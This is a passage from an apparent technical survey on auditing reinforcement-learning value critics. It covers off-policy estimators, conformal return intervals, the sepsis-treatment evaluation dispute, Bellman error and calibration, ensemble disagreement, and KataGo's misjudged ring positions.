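Records of the audited policy itself avoid this mismatch, but they can still mislead if episodes stop at a time limit. For robot manipulation, Wang and colleagues first learn values from successful episodes, then assign a timed-out episode the estimated progress of a similar state in a successful one. If the two states look alike but the robot in the timed-out episode has a damaged gripper, that estimate is too optimistic.

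### Three estimators and their assumptions

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) sorts existing methods into reweighting, learning a model, and combinations of both.

Importance sampling works here as it does for rare failures in a simulator, except that the weights correct for a different policy. If $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, the estimate is

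$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The method needs overlap, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the audited policy might take in the same state. The auditor also has to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the recorded state has to include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$, which adds some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns.

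To check a critic's prediction for a state in the middle of an episode, the auditor starts the product at that state. If the prediction is for a state and an action, the product starts with the action after that one.

Fitted Q evaluation trains a new critic for the audited policy. It repeatedly fits a function to one-step targets:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_i \Big(f(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma \sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')\Big)^2$$

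This avoids products of ratios, but the records must cover the states and actions the audited policy reaches. The chosen type of function must also be able to represent every target, a condition called Bellman completeness. If it can't, errors may grow exponentially with the horizon, according to *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a learned critic $\hat Q$ and uses weighted records to correct it:

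$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the audited policy's actions, and $w_{0:t}$ is the product of ratios up to step $t$. Given overlap, the estimate is correct on average if either the ratios or $\hat Q$ is correct. For a single step, its average error is the average product of the errors in the ratio and in $\hat Q$. If every estimated ratio is too high by 0.1 and every value is too high by 2, the estimate is off by only 0.2 on average. However, if the critic fails to predict a disaster, the correction is large, and the weights multiply it.

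### Exploding weights

Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the audited policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The mean is 1, as it should be, but the mean square is

$$\frac{1.8^2 + 0.2^2}{2} = 1.64$$

After 20 steps, the mean squared weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 19,800. The effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by this figure, so 100,000 episodes carry about as much information as five rollouts of the audited policy. Five rollouts without a failure would still allow a failure probability of up to 45 percent.

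The audited policy takes its preferred action at least 18 times out of 20 in 68 percent of its runs. Only about 20 of the 100,000 recorded episodes contain that many preferred actions. The most important pattern, 20 preferred actions in a row, makes up 12 percent of the audited policy's runs but has only a 9 percent chance of appearing in the records. If it appears, that one episode has a weight of about 127,000.

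The usual formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, may hide the problem because it uses only the weights in the sample. If the sample contains no episode of 20 preferred actions, the formula typically gives about 18 instead of five. An auditor who knows both policies' probabilities should also calculate the expected weights.

Training a network to predict the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. Foffano and colleagues note that over long horizons nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are enormous, so most networks learn to output zero. Marginalized importance sampling replaces the product of per-step ratios with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. This reduces the variance, but the auditor then has to estimate that ratio.

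### A second critic trained on the same records

Training a second critic with fitted Q evaluation and comparing its estimates with the original critic's can expose some of the original's mistakes. The second critic evaluates a fixed policy and never takes a maximum over actions, so it doesn't reproduce the overestimation that comes from selecting the highest estimate.

Suppose a robot always approached people slowly while it was collecting data, and the audited policy approaches quickly. Two critics trained on this data must extrapolate to high speeds. If they use similar networks and the data contain only safe encounters, both will probably predict that fast approaches are safe too. A missing sensor reading will also cause errors in both. Using different random seeds or a held-out set of episodes would reveal noise in the training, but neither would add data on fast approaches.

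Fitted Q evaluation can also introduce its own errors. One simulation in the Bellman calibration paper runs it for four rounds on a 120-step task with a discount factor of 0.985. If its estimates start from zero, four rounds would include only about 7 percent of the total discounted weight of the rewards. A correct prediction would look far too high when compared with the resulting critic.

### Bellman calibration

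*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first released in December 2025, proposes a check that needs neither full returns nor long products of weights. The auditor groups recorded states by predicted value and tests whether each group's prediction matches its average one-step target:

$$\hat v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\,\hat v(S') \;\big|\; \hat v(S) = \hat v(s)\big]$$

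Suppose a cost critic predicts 10 for one group of states. If the immediate cost averages 0.5, the critic's prediction for the next states averages 12, and the discount is 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.38. The original prediction is about 2.4 too low, judging by the critic's own later estimates.

Each transition needs only one importance ratio, so in the 90/10 policy example, 100,000 independent transitions have an effective sample size of about 61,000, compared with about five for 100,000 episodes of 20 steps. The first figure is higher because the audit relies on the critic for everything after the first step.

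To correct the scale, the auditor replaces each group's prediction with its average target, recalculates the targets from the new predictions, and repeats with the same groups. The paper also tests isotonic regression and recommends using it once to choose the groups, then averaging within them.

The main guarantee is an upper bound on this calibration error. With $n$ transitions and $B$ groups, the statistical part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(B/n)\log(n/B)}$ and doesn't grow with the horizon. The bound adds further terms for errors in the estimated ratios and for stopping too early. The proof doesn't assume Bellman completeness, but it does assume independent transitions, bounded rewards and weights, and a critic trained on other data. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so an auditor can't turn it into a numerical certificate.

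A small calibration error doesn't guarantee an accurate value. If $\Pi V^\pi$ is the best approximation of the true value that uses only the critic's prediction, and $\hat v_0$ is the perfectly Bellman-calibrated version of the critic, then

$$\|\hat v - V^\pi\| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\| + \|\hat v - \hat v_0\|$$

These errors are averages over the states where the process settles after the grouping. Calibration removes the second term. The first term depends on information missing from the critic's prediction, and a discount of 0.99 multiplies it by 100.

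In a small example, half of the recorded states are type A, which has no immediate cost and always leads to B. The other half are type B, which has a cost of 1 at every step forever. With a discount of 0.99, the true long-run costs are 99 for A and 100 for B. A critic that predicts 50 everywhere passes the test, because the average target is $0.5 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50$, yet it underestimates the cost by about half in every state. The best constant prediction, 99.5, would miss the true cost of B by only 0.5. The bound amplifies this to 50, which is exactly the critic's error at B.

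The paper's experiments are consistent with this. In simulations where the critic's ordering was useful but its scale was wrong, recalibration reduced the squared error by between 3 and 37 percent. On recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recommended version of recalibration cut the calibration error of a well-trained critic by 21 percent. However, the error in the estimated policy values fell by only 2 percent, and the critic's squared Bellman error didn't improve. The Hopper calibration used predictions for the recorded state-action pairs because several target policies overlapped too little with the data to give reliable weights.

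### High-confidence bounds

An importance-sampling estimate needs a confidence interval, but standard bounds are too wide to be useful when the weights are large. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, bounds the error of an average using the range of its terms. For a success probability estimated from 100,000 ordinary rollouts, the one-sided 95 percent margin is 0.004. With weights of up to 127,000, the margin is 493, although a probability can't exceed 1.

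Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it downwards. This is acceptable for a lower bound on reward if rewards can't be negative, but underestimating cost makes a policy look safer than it is. For cost, the auditor should instead find a lower bound on the probability of a safe run and subtract it from 1, which gives an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run.

Suppose all 100,000 episodes in the 90/10 example were safe, and the auditor caps the weights at about 1,570. The capped weights average 0.64, so the upper bound on the audited policy's failure probability is 36 percent before accounting for sampling error, and roughly 48 percent after accounting for it with a normal approximation. The auditor could therefore conclude only that the policy is safe in at least about 52 percent of its runs.

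### Conformal intervals for returns

A confidence bound concerns the average return, while a conformal interval is meant to contain the return of a single new episode, usually with 90 percent probability. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) claims the first method to give statistically sound conformal intervals in sequential decisions for a policy other than the one that generated the data. The method applies to a limited set of discrete actions.

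Foffano and colleagues use held-out episodes to adjust a predicted range of returns, as other conformal methods do, but give more weight to episodes whose start and return are more likely under the audited policy than under the behaviour policy. Adjusting the two ends separately lets the range shift towards the audited policy's returns, whereas a symmetric adjustment has to widen it in both directions.

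If the estimated weights are $\hat w$ and the true ones $w$, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90 percent by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|\hat w - w|$. An average absolute error of 0.1 would reduce it to 85 percent.

The test problem was stock ordering with 11 possible order sizes. The behaviour policy ordered at random 40 percent of the time, and the audited policies did so 15 to 65 percent of the time. Over 20 steps, the conformal intervals kept their target coverage. Over 40 steps, they still did better than an importance-sampling method without conformal adjustment, which reached 90 percent coverage only when the two policies were almost the same. For the most different policies, the product of the action-probability ratios has a mean square of about 56 after 20 steps and 3,200 after 40.

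Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid long products by using only $k$ recorded rewards. They draw the rest of the return from a learned distribution:

$$\tilde G^{(k)} = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k})$$

They then sample recorded segments in proportion to their weights and measure how far these artificial returns lie from the predicted mean. With five steps in the 90/10 example, the mean squared weight is only 12.

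The price appears in their guarantee. With unlimited calibration data, coverage can fall short of its target by half the average weight error plus

$$\sqrt{2L\,\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]}$$

where $L$ is the highest density of the returns and $\bar W_1$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions in any state. Suppose returns are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4 and the learned distribution is off by 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 5$, the guarantee drops from 90 percent to about 46 percent, even with perfect weights. Bringing the loss down to 5 percentage points would take about 436 recorded steps, and the weights would explode again.

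The measured coverage was much better. In two simulated problems with a discount of 0.8, the intervals covered close to 90 percent of returns for every $k$ from 1 to 5, while the learned quantiles alone covered too few. Coverage was also close to 90 percent on Mountain Car, a simple control task. But the policies differed only slightly. In the two-state problem, the mean squared weight grew by a factor of at most 1.06 per step, compared with 1.64 in the 90/10 example.

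Both kinds of interval can miss every disaster and still meet a 90 percent coverage target if disasters occur in only 1 percent of episodes. In the method of Gan and colleagues, the critic also supplies part of the outcome used to check it, so if the learned distribution omits an accident that happens after step $k$, the artificial returns omit it too.

### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Doctors often treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, trained a policy on records of about 17,000 hospital admissions and tested it on about 79,000 others. The policy chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its value, as estimated by importance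 sampling, was higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed the claim after examining the treatments the learned policy suggested for individual patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already warned that such evaluations can mislead because of high variance, incomplete summaries of a patient's history and hidden differences between patients.

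Few records match the policy for long. Three days contain 18 four-hour decisions, so if doctors choose the recommended combination half the time, only one patient in 262,144 will match throughout, and neither dataset would be expected to contain one. Giving the other actions a small probability keeps more patients in the calculation, but a few of them can still largely determine the result. Patients with short stays need fewer matches, so they may receive most of the weight even though they are not typical.

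Unmeasured causes can reverse the result. In an invented example, half of the patients are severely ill in a way the records don't show.

| Patients | Share treated | Mortality if treated | Mortality if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Severe | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| As recorded, both together | 50% | 36.5% | 14% |

Treatment helps both groups, but the treated patients die more often because most of them are severely ill. A policy that never treats anyone would have a mortality of 30 percent, but importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator would all estimate it at 14 percent, however many patients the records contain. Patients whose care matched this policy would also have far lower mortality than the others, so lower mortality among matching patients is weak evidence that a policy is good.

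An auditor can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. If the hidden cause can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of 2 from their recorded level, the mortality without treatment lies between 8 and 25 percent. The true figure is outside this range because the factor in the example is 9. With a factor of 9, the range is 2 to 59 percent, but the auditor can't tell from the records which factor is right.

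The choice of estimator also matters. Suppose 1,000 patients have importance weights that sum to 600, and one survivor has a weight of 300. If survivors hold 60 percent of the remaining weight, weighted importance sampling estimates a survival rate of 80 percent and ordinary importance sampling estimates 48 percent. If that patient had died, the estimates would be 30 and 18 percent. In their sepsis study, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found that the learned policy was also unstable. Changing the inputs, time step, reward or random seed could significantly change the treatments it recommended.

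More recently, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed a narrower decision by learning a rule for when to add vasopressin. The rule would give the drug to 87 percent of patients, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. Weighted importance sampling again gave the rule a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, and the adjusted odds of death were 19 percent lower when doctors had acted similarly to the rule. With only one decision to make, recorded treatment has fewer ways to diverge from the rule, and the researchers checked the result at other hospitals. But both comparisons still assume that the records contain every important reason why doctors started or withheld the drug, an assumption that a randomised trial wouldn't need.

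### Certificates for the data

Some guarantees from recorded data are sound because they are more modest. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select recorded episodes that appear safe and train a policy to imitate them. They label 200 random episodes as within or over a cost limit, then use the labels to test whether at most 25 percent of the selected episodes are unsafe. If 30 of the labelled episodes fall in the selection, the test passes only if no more than about four of them are unsafe.

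The procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. Where certification is rare, most of the certificates issued could still be false, so the bound does not mean that 90 percent of them are correct. When no selection passes, the procedure returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The certificate covers the training episodes, but the resulting policy may visit other states. The policies' average cost stayed within the limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, including all four for which the method issued certificates. On a swimming task without a certificate, the average cost was 59 against a limit of 20. These results come from running the policies, which an auditor with only recorded data can't do.

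### Catastrophes missing from the records

If no robot has ever opened a certain valve in either of two factories, the factories' records can be identical even though opening the valve is harmless in one and causes an explosion in the other. Any method that uses only the records must give the same answer for both factories, so it will be wrong about one of them, no matter how many more records of the same kind it gets.

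The auditor can still bound the failure probability if the audited policy seldom does anything the recorded data doesn't cover. Suppose it opens the valve in 2 percent of its runs, and the other runs contribute 1 percentage point to the failure probability. The total is then between 1 and 3 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the runs that open the valve could fail. To bound the expected cost, the auditor also needs a maximum cost for an explosion, because otherwise those runs could add any amount.

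If the behaviour policy did open the valve, but too rarely for an explosion to have occurred, more data would eventually reveal the danger. Until then, the $3/n$ bound applies. After 300 independent openings under the same conditions without an explosion, the probability per opening could still be 1 percent.

Any narrower estimate requires knowledge or assumptions from outside the records. An engineer might know the pressure at which a pipe bursts, or an auditor might assume that risk changes gradually with speed. Suppose a robot has driven safely at up to 2 metres per second, and the auditor assumes that its failure probability rises by at most 0.01 for each extra 0.1 metres per second. The upper bound on that probability is then 0.05 higher at 2.5 metres per second than at 2. The assumption would be wrong if the robot suddenly lost grip at 2.3 metres per second, and recordings made below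 that speed would not show this.

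## Warning signs that need no ground truth

An auditor with only recorded data can't run rollouts, and one with a simulator can't run them from every state. It would help to find wrong predictions by examining the critic itself. Possible warning signs include predictions that contradict each other, disagreement between several critics, unfamiliar inputs and patterns inside the network.

### How to test a warning sign

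An auditor can use a warning sign without ground truth, but needs ground truth to test whether the sign works. To run the test, the auditor uses rollouts from held-out states to measure the value error (the prediction minus the reference value), then checks whether a stronger sign goes with a larger error. Auditors often summarize the result with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect sign gives 1.

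A warning sign should also predict errors better than the size of the critic's own claim. Size is available without extra computation and often predicts errors well, because ranking by size selects the largest mistakes. Prasad made this comparison for predicted risk trade-offs, using a probe, a small model trained to flag unsupported claims from 13 features of the predicted distributions' shape. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the size of the claim alone. Both figures are probably inflated, since his audit could not refute small claims.

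For a safety filter, the dangerous errors are all in states with a predicted failure probability near zero. The predictions for these states are nearly identical, so a useful warning sign has to distinguish the good ones from the bad ones. Even a weak sign could save many rollouts. Suppose one of these states in 10,000 is badly mispredicted, and the sign flags 90 percent of the mispredicted states and 1 percent of the others. Fewer than one in 100 flagged states is badly mispredicted, but checking 100 flagged states finds about as many errors as checking 9,000 random ones.

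### A chain of consistent errors

The Bellman error measures how closely a prediction agrees with the next reward and the next prediction. If a robot is certain to crash in 99 steps, at a cost of 1 with no discounting, the true expected cost is 1 at every step. Suppose a critic predicts 0.01 at the start, 0.02 one step later, and so on up to 0.99 just before the crash. Each prediction is only 0.01 below its target, so the mean squared Bellman error is 0.0001. But the mean squared value error is 0.33, and at the start the critic rates the robot as almost safe even though the crash is certain.

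A second critic's estimate is off by 0.1 at every step, too high or too low at random. Its mean squared value error is only 0.01, but its mean squared Bellman error is about 0.02, or 200 times that of the first critic. An auditor who chose the critic with the smaller Bellman error would pick the less accurate one.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain this with a short identity. If $\Delta$ is the value error and $\epsilon$ the Bellman error, then

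$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Value errors in the same direction at neighbouring states cancel in the Bellman error, while those in opposite directions add up. With a discount of 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the value estimates could be off by anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 on average.

The identity implies that, in a deterministic system with a Bellman error of 0.4, at least one of the two neighbouring predictions is off by 0.2 or more. A small Bellman error, however, does not show that the predictions are accurate.

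By the earlier formula for leftover errors, the signed, discounted Bellman errors along the policy's own future add up to the value error. But for a complete run, this sum is just the prediction minus the return, so an auditor who uses it is still comparing predictions with outcomes.

Missing data makes the problem worse. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. If the data contains only the step from the first state to the second, a critic that predicts any number $C$ for the first and $C/\gamma$ for the second has zero Bellman error on the data. In safety records, the missing step is often the accident. If nobody recorded the last step of the robot's chain, a critic that predicts a cost of 0 throughout also has zero Bellman error on the data.

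### Bellman error on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the argument on five simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They trained critics to evaluate a fixed expert policy and measured the true values with rollouts. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q evaluation, holds the next prediction fixed while it adjusts the current one. The table gives the results for the humanoid, with value errors relative to the average true value. In the noisy data, half the actions were random and the rest had noise added.

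| Training method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | Expert policy | 1.11 | 6% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Expert policy | 45.58 | 2% |
| Direct minimisation | Noisy policy | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Noisy policy | 483.69 | 10% |

On the noisy data, the critic with the far smaller Bellman error had about six times the value error of the other critic. Fitted Q evaluation gave more accurate values on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

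A method that minimises the Bellman error will naturally score well on it, so comparing critics trained by different methods is a hard test of this measure. Among critics trained by the same method and evaluated on the policy's own data, Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between average Bellman error and average value error, so an auditor could use Bellman error to compare versions of one critic under those conditions. It is less useful for finding a single critic's bad predictions. When they trained critics on one run of 1,000 steps and plotted both errors at every step, the Bellman error depended more on how similar the value errors were at neighbouring steps than on how large they were.

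*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that two common interpretations of the one-step error give increasingly different numbers as networks become more nonlinear. An auditor should therefore state exactly how they computed the error and not rely on a figure from a training log.

### Random transitions and later replies

When chance affects the next state, the average squared one-step error includes the variance of the target. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot crashes one step later, with a penalty of 1 for crashing. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 before the toss and 1 or 0 after it. Its squared one-step errors are 0.25 and 0, a total of 0.25. A critic that also predicts 0.5 before the toss but 0.75 or 0.25 after it has squared errors of 0.0625 and 0.0625, a total of 0.125. The wrong critic scores better because it splits one large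 error into two smaller ones, whose squares add up to less. Removing this bias directly requires two independent next states from the same starting point, which a simulator can provide but recorded data usually can't.

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that Bellman errors fell out of favor partly because researchers estimated them badly. Their method trains a separate network to predict the average one-step target for each critic, then compares the critic with that prediction. They used it to choose the five most promising of 100 critics for each of 12 datasets from four Atari games. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible choice) to 100 (the best), the method scored between 65 and 95 across the games, while the raw squared error scored between 47 and 87. The computation took almost a week per dataset on six high-end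 graphics processors.

This doesn't contradict Fujimoto and colleagues, because the Atari scores measure how well the resulting policies played, not how accurate the critics were. Zitovsky and colleagues also say that, for success, the data must cover the possible states and actions and at least one candidate must have a low Bellman error. In a small test problem without such a candidate, the critic with the lowest Bellman error led to a return of 0.185, while the best available return was 0.953. Their bound on the value error divides the Bellman error by $\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)$, where $\psi$ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. If that share is one in a million and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is 100,000 times the Bellman error.

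Newer methods avoid squaring. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, multiply each one-step error by the prediction of a rival critic and average the products, so that random surprises cancel. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the difference between two critics instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-Q_j(s_t,a_t)\big)\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma Q_i(s_{t+1},\pi)\big)$$

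Here $Q_i(s_{t+1},\pi)$ is the average prediction over the audited policy's next actions. The method compares each critic with every other, subtracts from each result a penalty that depends on how much the two critics differ, and picks the critic whose worst result is smallest. In the coin example, the perfect critic's average is 0 and the other critic's is 0.03, so the test now favours the perfect critic.

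On recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper, the version with differences was often more accurate than Liu and colleagues' version. But both methods only choose between candidate critics. If every candidate misses the same accident, the test gives the states involved almost no weight, because the candidates barely differ there. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that the variant Liu and colleagues used in their experiments can choose badly when the critics differ mainly in rare states absent from the validation sample.

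### Disagreement between critics

An ensemble is a group of critics with different random starting weights and sometimes different training data. The critics should agree where the data determines the answer. Elsewhere, each extrapolates differently, so a wide spread in their estimates suggests that the data doesn't determine the answer.

The spread can't show an error that all members share. Write the prediction of member $i$ as

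$$Q_i = Q^\pi + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is the member's own. The spread depends only on the $e_i$. If five critics predict failure probabilities of 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 and the true probability is 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.0014 and their average is wrong by 0.49. Adding members makes the average less noisy but leaves $b$ unchanged.

Models in an ensemble can share an error because they were trained on the same data, as with the robot that only ever approached people slowly, or because they learn in the same way. Other Go programs misjudge ring positions as KataGo does, so an ensemble of them might have agreed on the wrong winner.

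Training an ensemble's critics on a shared target removes their disagreement even where their estimates are unreliable. Suppose a recorded state leads to an unfamiliar one, for which five critics predict costs of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. If each critic trains on its own prediction, their predictions for the recorded state will differ just as widely. If all five train on the average, they all learn to predict 10 for the recorded state and stop disagreeing there, although they have learned nothing about the unfamiliar state. TD3 trains both of its critics on the same target, so the gap between them is a poor measure of uncertainty.

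Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a worse effect. Many methods get a cautious estimate by subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its average reward prediction, then use that estimate as every member's target. Their analysis of very wide networks shows that this shared target can make the final estimate too optimistic. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in state A and 5 in state B, and the network generalises so that lowering B's value by 1 raises A's by 0.5. A loses 1 for its own uncertainty but gains 2.5 from B's penalty, a net bonus of 1.5. With independent targets, each member carries its own error through all the steps and the method computes the standard deviation at the end, so the penalty can't be negative.

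The researchers generated 1,000 small random problems and left out those where the calculation would diverge. In 221 of the problems, shared targets produced a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one state. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes, using only recorded data. In the two largest mazes, an ensemble of 64 critics with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method the researchers list. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, although the code differed by only two lines. Ensembles that need less computation, whose members share most of one network, also failed with most settings.

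Independence didn't always help. On simpler walking tasks, four critics that shared the lowest prediction as their target did as well as four independent ones, though the shared-target critics did worse on 7 of 12 datasets when their number was raised to 64. When the records covered only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's, even independent critics could need an extra penalty on actions outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that without examples of poor actions, the ensemble has no data from which to predict their values.

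These experiments measured how well the trained policies performed, so they are only indirect evidence about value error. Prasad's audit compared the average estimate of an ensemble of critics with measured returns, but it didn't test whether disagreement among the critics identified the false estimates.

The differences he found between separately trained agents suggest that disagreement between critics can expose errors peculiar to one training run. But the median estimate from the other agents' critics was also nearly uncorrelated with the measured risk, which may again be because these games contain few real trade-offs. The agents also follow different policies, so their critics could disagree without any of them being wrong. An auditor who wants to use disagreement as a warning sign should train every critic to evaluate the same policy.

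### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to check whether the state resembles the training data, without using the predictions. A distance detector measures how far the state is from its nearest training example, in the raw inputs or in the network's internal representation. A density detector fits a probability model to the training states and flags states to which the model assigns low probability. For either detector, the auditor can set the threshold using held-out normal states, for example so that 1 percent of them raise an alarm.

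Distance limits the error only under assumptions about the value function. Suppose the true value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the critic's prediction by at most $\hat L$. If $s_i$ is the nearest training state and $d$ the distance to it, then

$$|\Delta(s)| \le |\Delta(s_i)| + (L+\hat L)\,d$$

A small distance from a training state therefore helps only if the critic is right at that state and the true value does not jump between the two states. Safety values often jump. A robot with a wheel one centimetre past the edge of a platform is about to fall, while a robot with a wheel one centimetre short of the edge is not, even though the two positions are close by any ordinary measure.

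The critic may also be wrong on states it trained on. When Fujimoto and colleagues directly minimised the Bellman error on noisy data, the critic made large value errors on the kinds of states and actions it had seen in training. The false risk claims that Prasad found in Breakout after a lost ball also concern positions that every agent sees often in training. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag such states.

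The choice of representation can also affect which states a density-based detector flags. Suppose a robot's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second. A density model of speed assigns the same density to 1 and 9 metres per second. If the data is converted to kinetic energy, the density at 9 metres per second is only a ninth of the density at 1, because the high speeds are stretched over a wider range of energies. The detector may now flag the faster state, even though the robot and the critic are the same.

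Unfamiliarity also doesn't indicate the size or direction of an error. A detector can raise an alarm over a new wall colour even though the critic ignores colour, and it may miss a small patch of oil that the camera barely registers. Its alarms are still useful as evidence that the training data offers little support for the prediction. But the detector has to pass the same test on held-out states as the other warning signs before its alarms count as a sign of value error.

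### Near-identical inputs and internal features

KataGo can misjudge a board that barely differs from one it judges well. Wang and colleagues built pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, so that one board contained a complete ring and the other a broken one. In one pair from a real game, the change affected the score by at most one point and left the winner, the best next move and the status of every group unchanged. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

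Two states known to have the same true value can expose an error without any rollouts. If their predictions differ by 0.8, at least one is off by 0.4 or more. An expert, or a known symmetry such as a rotated board, must establish that the true values match. Like the Bellman error, this test can prove that there is a mistake but can't rule one out, since matching predictions can both be wrong.

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make its prediction, for the complete and the broken ring. KataGo's network had about 40 layers, and the layers they plotted each had 256 channels, with one number per channel for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the two rings across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

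They also kept the board fixed and compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions, and the same channels stood out. Across nine versions of KataGo, the two that had trained on rings diverged from the others mainly from layer 21 onwards. This suggests that the misjudgement arises late in the network, after it has processed the basic features of the board. The channels also differed when the ring was in no danger, but less strongly.

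The match between the two comparisons is good evidence that these channels are related to rings, but it doesn't show that they cause the wrong prediction. To test that, a researcher could run the network on the complete ring, replace only these channels with their values from the broken ring, and see whether the predicted winner changes. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen channels would be a control.

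A few hand-picked pairs also don't show that the channels predict value error. An auditor would have to record the channels in thousands of held-out positions, measure the true chance of winning by playing new games from those positions, and check whether the channels identify wrong predictions better than the predicted win probability does. Even if they did, the channels might reveal only this flaw. KataGo's trouble with the two-stone trick involves no ring, so there is little reason to expect the same channels to reveal it.
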